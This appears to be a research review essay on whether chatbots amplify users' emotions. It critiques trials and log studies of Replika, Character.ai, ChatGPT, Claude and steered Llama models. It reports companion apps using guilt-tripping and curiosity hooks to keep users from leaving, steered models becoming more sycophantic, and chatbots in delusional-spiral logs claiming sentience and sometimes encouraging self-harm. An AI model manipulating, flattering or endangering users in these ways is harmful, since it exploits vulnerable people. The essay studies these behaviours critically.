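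For the main audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. After four exchanges of small talk, GPT-4o said goodbye, and the researchers recorded the app's reply. Of 1,200 farewells, 37% received a reply that used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty ("You're leaving already?"). Others tried to make the user curious, for example by mentioning a selfie the companion had supposedly just taken, or described physically holding the user back.

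In experiments with 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues put manipulative replies to users' goodbyes into controlled chats and measured what people did next. These replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large partly because people normally do very little after saying goodbye, so even a few extra messages are a large relative increase.

The data supported curiosity and anger as explanations for why people stayed, but not enjoyment. The anger was the kind people feel when someone tries to restrict their freedom, called reactance, and some users apparently kept typing to object. As with the mediation analysis in the anger study, nobody randomised the curiosity or the anger, so their role is less certain than the effect of the farewell.

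The chatbot expressed neediness and the user felt irritation, so the anger here is not contagion. It is amplification only if the user was already annoyed. But a longer conversation can mean that the user is angry, which undermines a common assumption about engagement. That matters if developers train models on how long people keep chatting. The tactics may not be profitable either. In the last experiment, they made people more likely to say they would leave the app and speak badly of it, especially when the wording was clingy or coercive.

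### From ChatGPT to a colleague

*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) varied the user's messages, whereas the experiments above varied the chatbot's replies. It then looked at how the user treated another person. The participants, American employees with supervisory duties, worked with GPT-4o on a public statement for a toy company and on an ethical dilemma. As they worked, they had to praise the chatbot, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral. Those told to blame it wrote that it should be ashamed of its answers.

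Afterwards, without AI help, each participant answered an email from an imaginary subordinate called Jamie, who had admitted forgetting a critical product test. The analysis covers 151 of these replies. Replies from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored 2.21 for negative emotion, compared with 1.38 for replies from people who had praised it, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. They also scored higher for hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 against 1.61).

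The significant differences were all between blame and praise. Bernays and colleagues don't report one between blame and the neutral condition, so praising the software may have made people gentler with Jamie as much as blaming it made them harsher. People who had expressed anger at ChatGPT didn't stand out either, which is some evidence against the idea that a bad mood carried over, because anger should have carried over at least as well as blame.

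Practice is a simpler explanation. Participants in the blame condition had spent several messages telling an underperforming assistant that it should be ashamed, so they had phrases ready when their next task was to write to an underperforming assistant. The outcome was the wording of one email written within five minutes, which can't show whether participants were still irritated or still playing the supervisor.

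## Chatbot trials lasting weeks

A chatbot that cheers a user up at first may do so less after weeks of use, or may make them more eager to chat again. Experiments with a single conversation can't detect either change, so several research teams have had people use a chatbot regularly for three to six weeks. The teams mainly studied loneliness, attachment and mental health, and only some reported how participants' mood changed.

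### A dial for friendliness

The most informative of these trials for mood comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a model's "relationship-seeking", meaning behaviour aimed at befriending the user, including warmth, humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure.

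Instructing a model to be friendly is easy, but users can undo the instruction by asking for a different style. In simulated conversations, requests to be less friendly lowered instructed models' relationship-seeking scores by about four points on a ten-point scale. A drop that large would have erased the difference between the groups in a trial.

Kirk and colleagues therefore changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every fragment of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

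steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ sets the strength and direction. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 it is at its most relationship-seeking, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

To find the vector, the researchers generated thousands of paired replies to the same messages, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. If a user mentions a hard day, the relationship-seeking reply might claim that the assistant has had days like that too, while the relationship-avoiding reply might list ways to unwind. A training procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it made the model more likely to write relationship-seeking replies and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal numbers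 anyone can download and alter.

A check with 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Requests to change style hardly affected the steered model. The researchers also scored 100 other models released from 2023 to 2025. The median 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at λ = 0.28, so users of ordinary assistants are already talking to models that lean towards relationship-seeking.

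The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. If people feel better after talking to a warm model, this may be partly because it agrees with them more.

Relationship-seeking also differs from mirroring. A friendly model can respond cheerfully to sadness, so increasing λ doesn't necessarily increase *g*, the strength of mirroring in the simple loop.

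### A small lift in mood

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults, recruited to resemble the national population, chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 89% completed the trial. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a setting of λ, to either emotional and personal topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

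Another 1,506 people chatted once and answered questions again a month later. They came from the same pool of volunteers as the people who chatted for four weeks, but participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other. Any difference in results between the studies could therefore reflect who took part in each.

People rated their valence and arousal immediately before and after chatting, though according to the methods section, only for conversations on emotional topics. After adjusting for mood before the chat, Kirk and colleagues found that valence was 2.53 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) than with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0).

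Because λ was assigned at random, this is good evidence that a model's manner affects how people say they feel. The effect is small, about 0.13 standard deviations if the standard deviation of mood is 20 points. Some of it may be politeness towards the warmer models. Some could also come from cold models putting people in a worse mood, since the comparison is between warm models and cold ones.

The advantage of relationship-seeking models shrank over the month. Valence after chats with them fell by roughly a tenth of a point per session, while it barely changed with relationship-avoiding models. Arousal declined with both kinds of model.

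The researchers also gave everyone questionnaires before and after the month. They combined the answers on depression, anxiety and general well-being into an emotional health score, and those on loneliness and social connection into a social health score. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score.

This doesn't contradict the lift in mood, because a lift this small would be hard to detect in a monthly questionnaire. In the daily studies of emotional inertia, roughly 40% of a feeling carried over to the next day. If the same is true here, daily lifts of 2.5 points would build up until people started each chat about 1.7 points happier than they would have been otherwise. That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation of 20 points, and the trial could not reliably detect an effect that small on emotional health.

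### What the average leaves out

The 2.53 points are a shift in average mood, which could accompany amplification, damping or neither. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to fit an equation such as

mood after = *a* + *c* × mood before + *d* × λ + *e* × λ × mood before

Here *c* is how much of the starting mood remains when λ is 0, and *d* and *e* together determine how much a friendlier model raises or lowers mood. Friendlier models make people's final mood depend more on their starting mood if *e* is positive, which is the sign of amplification, and less if *e* is negative.

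Kirk and colleagues' published model has terms for mood before the chat and for λ, but no *e*. In the model, the effect of λ can vary with time, topic and memory, but not with the user's mood before the chat. Their data would suit the test well, because the same people rated their mood before and after chats on many days. These repeated ratings would also help to correct for random error.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether characteristics measured at the outset, such as age, religion and mental health, made people especially sensitive to the combination of a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics. None of the 104 tests remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. This is mildly reassuring about people with poorer mental health. But these tests can't replace a test of starting mood, because someone with good mental health can still be furious at the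 start of a particular chat.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each chat how engaging and likeable the model was. They measured wanting mainly through what they call separation distress, by asking people each week how sad they felt when conversations ended.

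In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, they still rated them higher, but only by 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. People did not find the relationship-seeking models significantly more helpful overall at any point. Developers who train models on ratings from first conversations will overestimate how much people like relationship-seeking models after a month.

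Separation distress was about 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with friendlier models. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the model. Liking and attachment peaked at moderate friendliness and were lower at λ = 1, the most effusive setting.

I think the case for growing "wanting" is weaker than these trends suggest. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some sadness at the end of a month-long routine is normal, and distress also rose among people with cold models. The distress is also a new feeling that the chats created, so its rise doesn't show that the model amplified feelings people already had.

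What people say they intend to do is better evidence. People assigned to relationship-seeking models became about 6 points more likely than those assigned to cold models to say they would seek companionship or emotional support from AI in future. A single chat made no detectable difference a month later.

The researchers also measured behavior by letting participants choose, at the end, whether to say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. About 44% did so, compared with 28% in the single-chat study. But people with relationship-seeking models were not significantly more likely overall to say goodbye than people with relationship-avoiding ones, perhaps because some were curious how a very cold model would respond.

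Kirk and colleagues treat a fall in liking for the model, combined with a rise in separation distress, as a sign of dependency forming. Nearly a quarter of participants showed this pattern over time, but a quarter would have shown it if both ratings had drifted at random, because they sorted people by the direction of each change, however small. The difference between randomised groups is more informative, with relationship-seeking models producing the pattern in about one extra person in every 20.

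### Talking about feelings every day

People who discussed emotional topics with a chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The study assigned topics at random, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the emotional conversations did a little harm or the political ones did a little good.

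Kirk and colleagues prefer the second explanation. Compared with people who had chatted once, those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, while those who discussed emotional topics did not differ. On this view, emotional chats take up time that people could have spent on something better for them. However, this explanation depends on a non-randomised comparison between the two studies. Discussing personal problems every weekday may also make people more aware of them when they fill in a questionnaire, even if the problems are no worse.

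Reliance increased more clearly. Kirk and colleagues measured this by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. The gap in reliance between emotional and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. But people found emotional conversations less helpful as the month went on.

*Situating Vulnerability* describes a similar pattern, in which each reassurance brings relief but people come to need more of it. The trial supports only part of that account. Reliance grew and emotional health did not improve, but acting on good advice also counts as reliance, and the trial did not measure whether anxiety returned more strongly between chats.

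### Heavy use in the ChatGPT trial

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also describe it in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, along with an analysis of OpenAI's platform data.

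The trial randomly assigned people to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). Shi and colleagues explain that people in the personal and non-personal groups received a prompt each day, while people in the open-ended groups talked about whatever they liked.

The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Fang and colleagues found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of them. But people who used ChatGPT more tended to finish the month lonelier and more dependent on it.

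The second finding is a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the daily minimum. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week, and she starts talking to ChatGPT for an hour every night. By the end she will be a heavy user and probably lonely, even if the chats don't affect her or help a little. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day doesn't correct for this, because she wasn't lonely then. Heavy use could still cause loneliness, for instance by replacing evenings with friends, but researchers would have to randomise the amount of use to find out.

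How much participants choose to use a chatbot can also distort comparisons between the randomised groups. Phang and colleagues describe the effects of voice on well-being as depending on the user's initial emotional state and total usage. Dividing participants by initial state is sound because it was fixed before anyone received a voice, but dividing them by total usage is not, because the voice may have influenced it. If moderately lonely people chat for a long time with an expressive voice, but only the loneliest do so with a neutral one, then the heavy users of the two voices are different kinds of people.

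An effect that depends on the user's initial emotional state is close to what an amplification study is designed to detect. But these outcomes cover weeks, so they can't show whether a user who was angry at the start of a chat was angrier by the end.

Shi and colleagues used the same trial to study whom people want to confide in. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, to talk about personal issues. Preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when conversations turned personal. In their five-minute experiments, they had asked about future choices immediately after the chat, so the trial result suggests that the shift isn't just a passing reaction. Personal conversations may not fully explain the shift, because people in the open-ended groups decided how personal to get, and someone already warming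 to AI may confide in it more.

Longer observational studies have the same problem as the findings on heavy use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. Repeated surveys can show which came first, but a third cause, such as moving to a new city, could lead to chatbot use and then to loneliness.

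### Replika against word games

Everyone in the trials by Kirk and Fang used a chatbot, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a comparison group with a different activity. The researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games are a good comparison because they also involve typing words alone on an app that offers something new every day.

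The 155 people who finished did the task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Replika had no significant effect on loneliness or on social health, which covers feelings such as belonging in one's community. But with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The groups did differ on one measure, the desire for company. People rated statements such as "I want or need company right now" from 1 to 5, and the Replika group averaged 1.95 on day 7, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The gap was similar on day 14 and no longer significant on day 21. Replika might have made people want company more, or reminded them that they lacked it. The difference could also be chance, since Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups on five measures at several points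 in the month. Wanting company isn't the same as being in a bad mood, and the trial's main outcomes didn't include mood.

The trial also shows why researchers shouldn't simply ask users whether a chatbot has helped them. People who saw Replika as more humanlike gave it more credit for improving their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last day. But how humanlike they found Replika was not significantly related to their social health scores. They may have reported a benefit because of how they saw Replika rather than because their social lives had changed.

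### An app that made students calmer

The clearest improvement in affect over several weeks comes from a well-being app called Flourish. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use the app at least twice a week for six weeks or to join a waiting list. The app asks how the user feels, offers a conversation with a chatbot called Sunnie, and then suggests an activity, such as journaling, taking a walk or complimenting someone.

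Students with the app reported more positive affect than those on the waiting list, by 0.23 standard deviations in week four and 0.33 in week six. Negative affect, which combined depression, anxiety and anger, did not change. Longer questionnaires on depression, anxiety and stress also showed no significant effect.

Cachia and colleagues measured positive affect as a combination of calm, well-being and vigour. Calm rose among students with the app, well-being fell among those without it, and vigour did not change significantly in either group. The researchers might have missed much of the effect if they had used the PANAS, which has no item for calm. Without a control group, they would also have missed that part of the app's benefit was preventing a decline in well-being during the term.

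The students knew whether they had the app, so their expectations might explain some of the rise in calm, but expectations don't easily explain why negative affect stayed the same. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and another advises it and holds shares. The colleagues who recruited students and collected the data declared no such interests.

Even if the whole benefit is real, the chatbot may not have caused it. Students who give more compliments and take more walks might feel calmer without ever talking to Sunnie. When asked what using the app had been like, 22% attributed benefits to the chatbot and 8% to the activities, but people often misjudge what has helped them.

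Cachia and colleagues also tested whether the effects depended on students' initial mental health, and found nothing significant after correcting for the number of tests. This is only weak evidence that the app helped everyone equally, because detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting one effect, and the study was barely large enough to detect the benefit.

### Why the results differ

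The four trials seem to disagree about whether chatbots improve people's lives, but each compared a different product with a different alternative.

| Trial | Product | Compared with | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama, steered to be warm | Llama, steered to be cold | Slightly better mood after chats; no detectable effect on emotional or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with another voice, text or topic | No significant effects on loneliness or dependence |
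| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika | Word games | No significant effects on loneliness or social health |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish | A waiting list | More positive affect, less loneliness; negative affect unchanged |

Flourish was compared with a waiting list, which is the easiest comparison because any benefit from having a pleasant daily task, getting attention from researchers or expecting to feel better counts in Flourish's favour. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with games that many people enjoy. If they had used a waiting list, both Replika and the games might have looked mildly beneficial. The hardest comparison may be with other people. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) lists a study of loneliness that compares a supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer.

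The products also have different purposes. Flourish directs users towards other people and activities away from the screen, while Replika is meant to be a companion itself. Loneliness could therefore fall among Flourish users without changing among Replika users, even if both chatbots are equally kind. The Flourish students were also in the middle of a college term, when loneliness was falling in both groups, so they had plenty of opportunities to meet people when the app encouraged them to.

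Dropout can also bias the results. About 89% of people completed Kirk's four-week trial and 85% completed the Replika trial. In the Flourish trial, the week-six statistics suggest that only about 350 of the 486 students were still answering. If students who found the app irritating stopped responding, the remaining answers would make it look better than it was. Cachia and colleagues included students regardless of how much they used the app, but they had no later answers from those who stopped responding.

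The outcomes also cover different periods. A rating taken right after a chat can detect a lift in mood that fades within hours, while a loneliness questionnaire may miss it. Kirk's trial included both kinds of measure and found an effect only on the ratings taken right after chats. Guingrich and Graziano's surveys could well have missed a small lift after chats with Replika.

All four trials also asked people to use a chatbot on a schedule. In everyday life, people choose when to open one and may do so because they are upset. Shi and colleagues' short experiments suggest that choice matters, since people rated an AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI. Most people are also near their usual mood during scheduled chats, so an assistant has little feeling to amplify or dampen. In Kirk's trial, the employee whose colleague stole the analysis would have been furious in one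 session and in their usual mood for perhaps nineteen others.

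## What records of real conversations show

Trials that schedule when people talk to a model mostly miss the conversations people start because they are angry, lonely or thrilled about something. Companies' logs contain millions of these conversations. But nobody assigned the replies at random, and a log can't show how the user would have felt without those replies.

Two 2025 studies of real conversations reached opposite conclusions, and neither conclusion follows from the study's evidence. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* reports that people's messages to Claude grow slightly more positive during a conversation, and presents this as a sign that Claude doesn't amplify negative patterns. *Illusions of Intimacy*, by Minh Duc Chu and colleagues, reports that companion chatbots mirror and amplify users' emotions.

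### Messages to Claude become slightly more positive

Anthropic randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025. An automated system discarded requests for content such as social media posts and cover letters. It then selected 131,484 conversations (2.9% of the total) in which people wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay.

To study emotional tone, Anthropic left out roleplay and kept only conversations with at least six user messages. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the user's messages on a five-point scale, which the company converted to numbers from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, the last three messages were slightly more positive than the first three.

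An average could hide a group of users who get much worse while everyone else improves. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) checks for this by plotting the change in every conversation. The changes formed a single cluster near zero, without a second group of steep falls. No change was the most common result, and rises outweighed falls. This is good evidence that steep declines in tone are uncommon when people talk to Claude about their troubles.

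The ratings are rough. Haiku correctly classified 92.4% of a set of film reviews as positive or negative, but only 67.6% of a set of tweets when "neutral" was a third option. Even the best published system scored only 73.4% on the tweets, though. Random mistakes would add noise to the results but would not make conversations seem to improve.

A bigger concern is that the classifier is instructed to ignore the subject of a message and rate only the emotion it expresses. The instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of positive sentiment. This measures tone consistently, but if a suicidal user went from panic to calm resolve, the study would record an improvement.

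### Why people would sound better anyway

People often open a chat when they are upset, and they usually begin by describing the problem. Later messages may sound milder because the user has moved on to practical matters, such as writing an email to a manager. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that this pattern may come from how conversations naturally unfold.

Even with a perfect measure of feeling, scores would probably rise because of regression to the mean. How someone feels depends partly on their usual level and partly on temporary causes, such as a bad meeting. People who seek help at a low point are more likely than others to be facing unusually bad temporary causes. Later, those causes will on average be less bad, so these people will tend to feel closer to their usual level.

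If early and late mood vary by the same amount, the expected size of this effect is easy to calculate:

expected late distance from usual = correlation between early and late mood × early distance from usual

Suppose users start 0.4 below their usual mood on Anthropic's scale, and early and late mood correlate at 0.5. Even if the assistant has no effect, we should expect them to end only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 below their usual mood. That is a rise of 0.2, or two-fifths of the distance between "negative" and "neutral".

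The table compares this with two assistants that do have an effect. The values are again invented.

| Effect of the assistant | Early mood, relative to usual | Late mood, relative to usual | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Damping | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Amplification | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 |

Mood rises in every row, so a slight rise is compatible with damping, with no effect and with mild amplification.

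The expected rise would be smaller if mood changed little during a conversation. If the correlation between starting and ending mood were 0.8, users would end 0.32 below their usual level, a rise of only 0.08. But Anthropic describes the rise it found as slight, so even a small regression to the mean could explain much of it.

Anthropic can't subtract this effect because it doesn't know how its users write on an ordinary day. For each type of conversation, the sample averaged at most 1.15 conversations per user. The company also acknowledges that it measured language rather than emotional states and can't make causal claims. These limits are hard to reconcile with its suggestion that Claude doesn't amplify negative patterns.

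### What companion chatbots' replies reveal

Chu and colleagues used images that people had posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI. They used one model to extract over 30,000 conversations from the screenshots and another to score each turn from 0 to 1 on each of eight emotions. The conversations averaged about five and a half turns.

The researchers then predicted the emotion in each chatbot reply from the same emotion in the user's preceding message. The slope was positive for all eight emotions, ranging from 0.07 for surprise to 0.33 for joy, with anger at 0.11 and sadness at 0.17. The anger slope means that when a user's anger score is 0.5 higher, the reply's anger score is about 0.06 higher on average.

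Companion chatbots mirror their users' emotions, but they mirror anger much less than joy. They also express less anger than their users overall. Mistakes by the emotion classifier would make mirroring look weaker than it is.

All of these slopes measure how strongly the chatbot mirrors the user (*g* in the simple loop), not how the mirroring affects the user.

Chu and colleagues base their claim of amplification on another test. In each conversation, they found the first user message that scored above 0.5 for any emotion, then compared the reply's score for that emotion with the chatbot's average. Replies scored above average for all eight emotions, which they interpret as escalation.

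Any mirroring would produce this result. Suppose users' anger averages 0.10 and the chatbot's averages 0.05. When a user's anger jumps to 0.80, a slope of 0.11 predicts an anger score of 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.70, or about 0.13, for the reply. That is more than twice the chatbot's average, so it counts as escalation, even though the reply is far calmer than the user's message. The researchers could have tested for escalation by comparing each reply with the message it answered, but testing for amplification would have required comparing what users felt after angrier and calmer replies.

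The study also tried to identify who sets the tone. Users were the first to express strong emotion for seven of the eight emotions, so Chu and colleagues regard chatbots as mainly reactive. The evidence on harmful language is less clear. They write that users overwhelmingly initiate it, but their table lists 2,339 first uses of harassing language by chatbots and 1,947 by users over the first four turns. Screenshots are also limited evidence of who started, because the person who posts one chooses where it begins, and its first turn may be the hundredth in the conversation.

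People also don't post screenshots of dull conversations, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection overrepresents extreme exchanges. Almost 27% of the exchanges contained something that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.5 for sexual content, violence, harassment or self-harm. Humour was the most common theme in other Reddit users' comments on harmful exchanges. People would rarely share a screenshot of a chatbot answering a furious message sensibly, so mirroring probably looks stronger in this collection than in ordinary use.

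### A few users account for much of the emotion

Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a few people, so averages are a poor guide to risk. Besides their randomised trial, Phang and colleagues ran 25 automated classifiers on more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most people triggered most of the classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a small number triggered them in more than half.

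If 2% of an assistant's users end their conversations 20 points angrier than they otherwise would, on a 100-point scale, and the other 98% end 1 point calmer, average anger falls by more than half a point. Even a perfectly randomised comparison of averages would then show that the assistant reduces anger.

Phang and colleagues also followed the heavy users for up to three months. For each person, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that contained a given sign. Most lines were flat or falling, but those of a small group rose. The researchers say they can't tell whether the model or something else in people's lives caused the increases.

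The falling lines are just as hard to interpret. People entered the heavy-use group on a day when their voice messages put them among the top 1,000 users, which was probably unusual for many of them. If people's heaviest days are also their most emotional ones, emotional use would fall afterwards through regression to the mean, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

### A chatbot nobody asked for

One difficulty with logs is that users choose when to start a conversation. Comment Robert, a chatbot on the Chinese social network Weibo, instead starts the exchange by commenting on users' posts, which it reportedly picks at random. Its comments range from heartwarming to harsh, and recipients share screenshots of them in a community called the Robert Victims Alliance, which has over 390,000 members.

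In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,946 of these exchanges from 2024. They split each one into the user's original post, Robert's comment and any reaction from the user. They scored the sentiment of each part, partly to see whether Robert amplified, neutralised or reversed the emotion in the post. They concluded that Robert's remarks could bring warmth and humour, but that some hid hostility behind polite wording and the chatbot often fell short of users' emotional needs.

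This record has an advantage over Chu's analysis of mirroring because it includes what users wrote after the reply. But what they wrote is often about Robert. Someone who posts about failing an exam and then complains that even the robot is bullying them may be amused, hurt or both, and the complaint doesn't show whether they feel worse about the exam. They also wrote the complaint for an audience that enjoys such stories, and people who ignored Robert's comment had no reason to submit it.

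If Robert really does choose posts at random, Weibo could compare the later posts of users who received a comment with those of users who didn't. That would be a much better study than one of the Robert Victims Alliance, which includes only users who received a comment.

### Before and after a companion

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" with three other groups: people who discussed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't post about AI assistants at all. The study covered everything the Replika users had posted in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum.

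Yuan and colleagues ran a quasi-experiment, meaning that they tried to construct a fair comparison without assigning anyone to a group. They first matched Replika users with non-users who, based on their earlier behaviour, had been about equally likely to take it up. They then compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If a score for lonely language rises from 10 to 16 among Replika users and from 10 to 12 among the matched non-users, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4.

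After their first Replika post, users wrote more about grief and about other people than expected from the comparison. Their language also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The method removes lasting differences between the groups, so it still works if Replika users were always lonelier. But it is only reliable if both groups would have changed by the same amount without Replika, and the reasons people turn to a companion make this doubtful. In one post that Yuan and colleagues paraphrase, someone who has been losing friends asks whether Replika could help. That person's language might well have become lonelier over the next year without any chatbot. A bereavement could also lead someone both to download Replika and to write about grief.

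The starting date is uncertain too, because it is the date of a user's first post in a Replika forum, which may come months after they first used the app. People may join a forum about their companion when something has gone wrong. The forum also gives them a new place to talk about loneliness and relationships, so an increase in lonely language could come from a change of subject unless the analysis excludes posts in those forums.

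### Grief after an update

Changes to a companion app come closer to an experiment, because they affect many users on the same day and no user chose the date. Chu and colleagues cite research in which updates and new moderation rules set off intense grief and anger, much like people's reactions to losing a relationship. If posts about grief surge on the day of an update, the users' own circumstances are unlikely to explain it, because they wouldn't all change at once.

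This is fairly strong evidence that changing a chatbot's behaviour can affect people's feelings. In the ChatGPT survey by Phang and colleagues, heavy users also reported slightly more distress than other users when the model's voice or personality changed.

It is weak evidence of amplification, though. The grief is a new feeling about losing a companion, and the tone of the companion's replies may not have strengthened it. Users also read each other's angry posts, so some of the emotion may have spread between people on the forum. And we can't count posts to learn how many users were upset, because those who didn't mind the change had little reason to write one.

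### Delusional spirals

Some records come from people who lost touch with reality during long exchanges with chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Jared Moore of Stanford University, who led the research, said that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these delusional spirals, as Dupré reported in March 2026 in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

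A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes for behaviour such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. Its labels matched those of the majority of human judges on 77.9% of a test sample. It detected delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and claims of sentience or feelings in 21.2% of chatbots' messages.

In one of the worst cases, a user came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, talked about killing the company's employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Across all 19 logs, the researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

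A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person to harm themselves has failed, whether or not the reply changed what the person did. But we can't tell from the logs how often chatbots made a crisis worse, because we'd need to know what would have happened otherwise.

Some of the paper's figures conflict. It puts the share of chatbot messages with signs of sycophancy at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. It also gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts, 33% and 17%. The 17% may be a mix-up, because it is almost identical to the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence (16.7%).

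Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. They say the romance might have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved might have been more likely both to write such messages and to continue.

### Who influenced whom

Mehta and colleagues tried to separate the chatbot's influence on the user from the user's influence on the chatbot in the same group's logs. Their model uses earlier messages by both parties to predict whether a message will endorse a delusion. Leaving out the chatbot's influence on the user made the predictions significantly worse. The user's influence on the chatbot was much stronger at first but faded faster, so after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was larger.

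This kind of evidence is called Granger causality. It means that the chatbot's messages help predict what a user writes next, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it takes the order of events into account, but a third factor can still produce it. For example, a user who has stopped sleeping may become more delusional over several hours. If the chatbot responds to each hint slightly before the user states the idea outright, its messages can predict the user's without causing them.

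Labeling errors make this more likely. The automated system missed about a fifth of the user messages that human judges thought endorsed a delusion. If the chatbot's reply to a missed message also endorses the delusion, the user's next delusional message can look like an effect of that reply.

A published clinical case is similarly ambiguous. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a patient whose psychosis first appeared during chatbot use and who relapsed after returning to the chatbot. When symptoms return along with a suspected cause, this is usually evidence that the cause is real, but the patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could explain the relapse.

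Augustin and colleagues hypothesize that such episodes develop through an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have experienced them. In this spiral, three habits work together: chatbots copy the user's style of language, generate content around the user's personal history and ideas, and validate the user's beliefs. For example, when one man asked ChatGPT to look for hidden messages on a receipt from a Chinese restaurant, it agreed that the receipt needed analysis and claimed to find references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. Augustin and colleagues have some evidence for each habit but none yet that the three combine in this way. They state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

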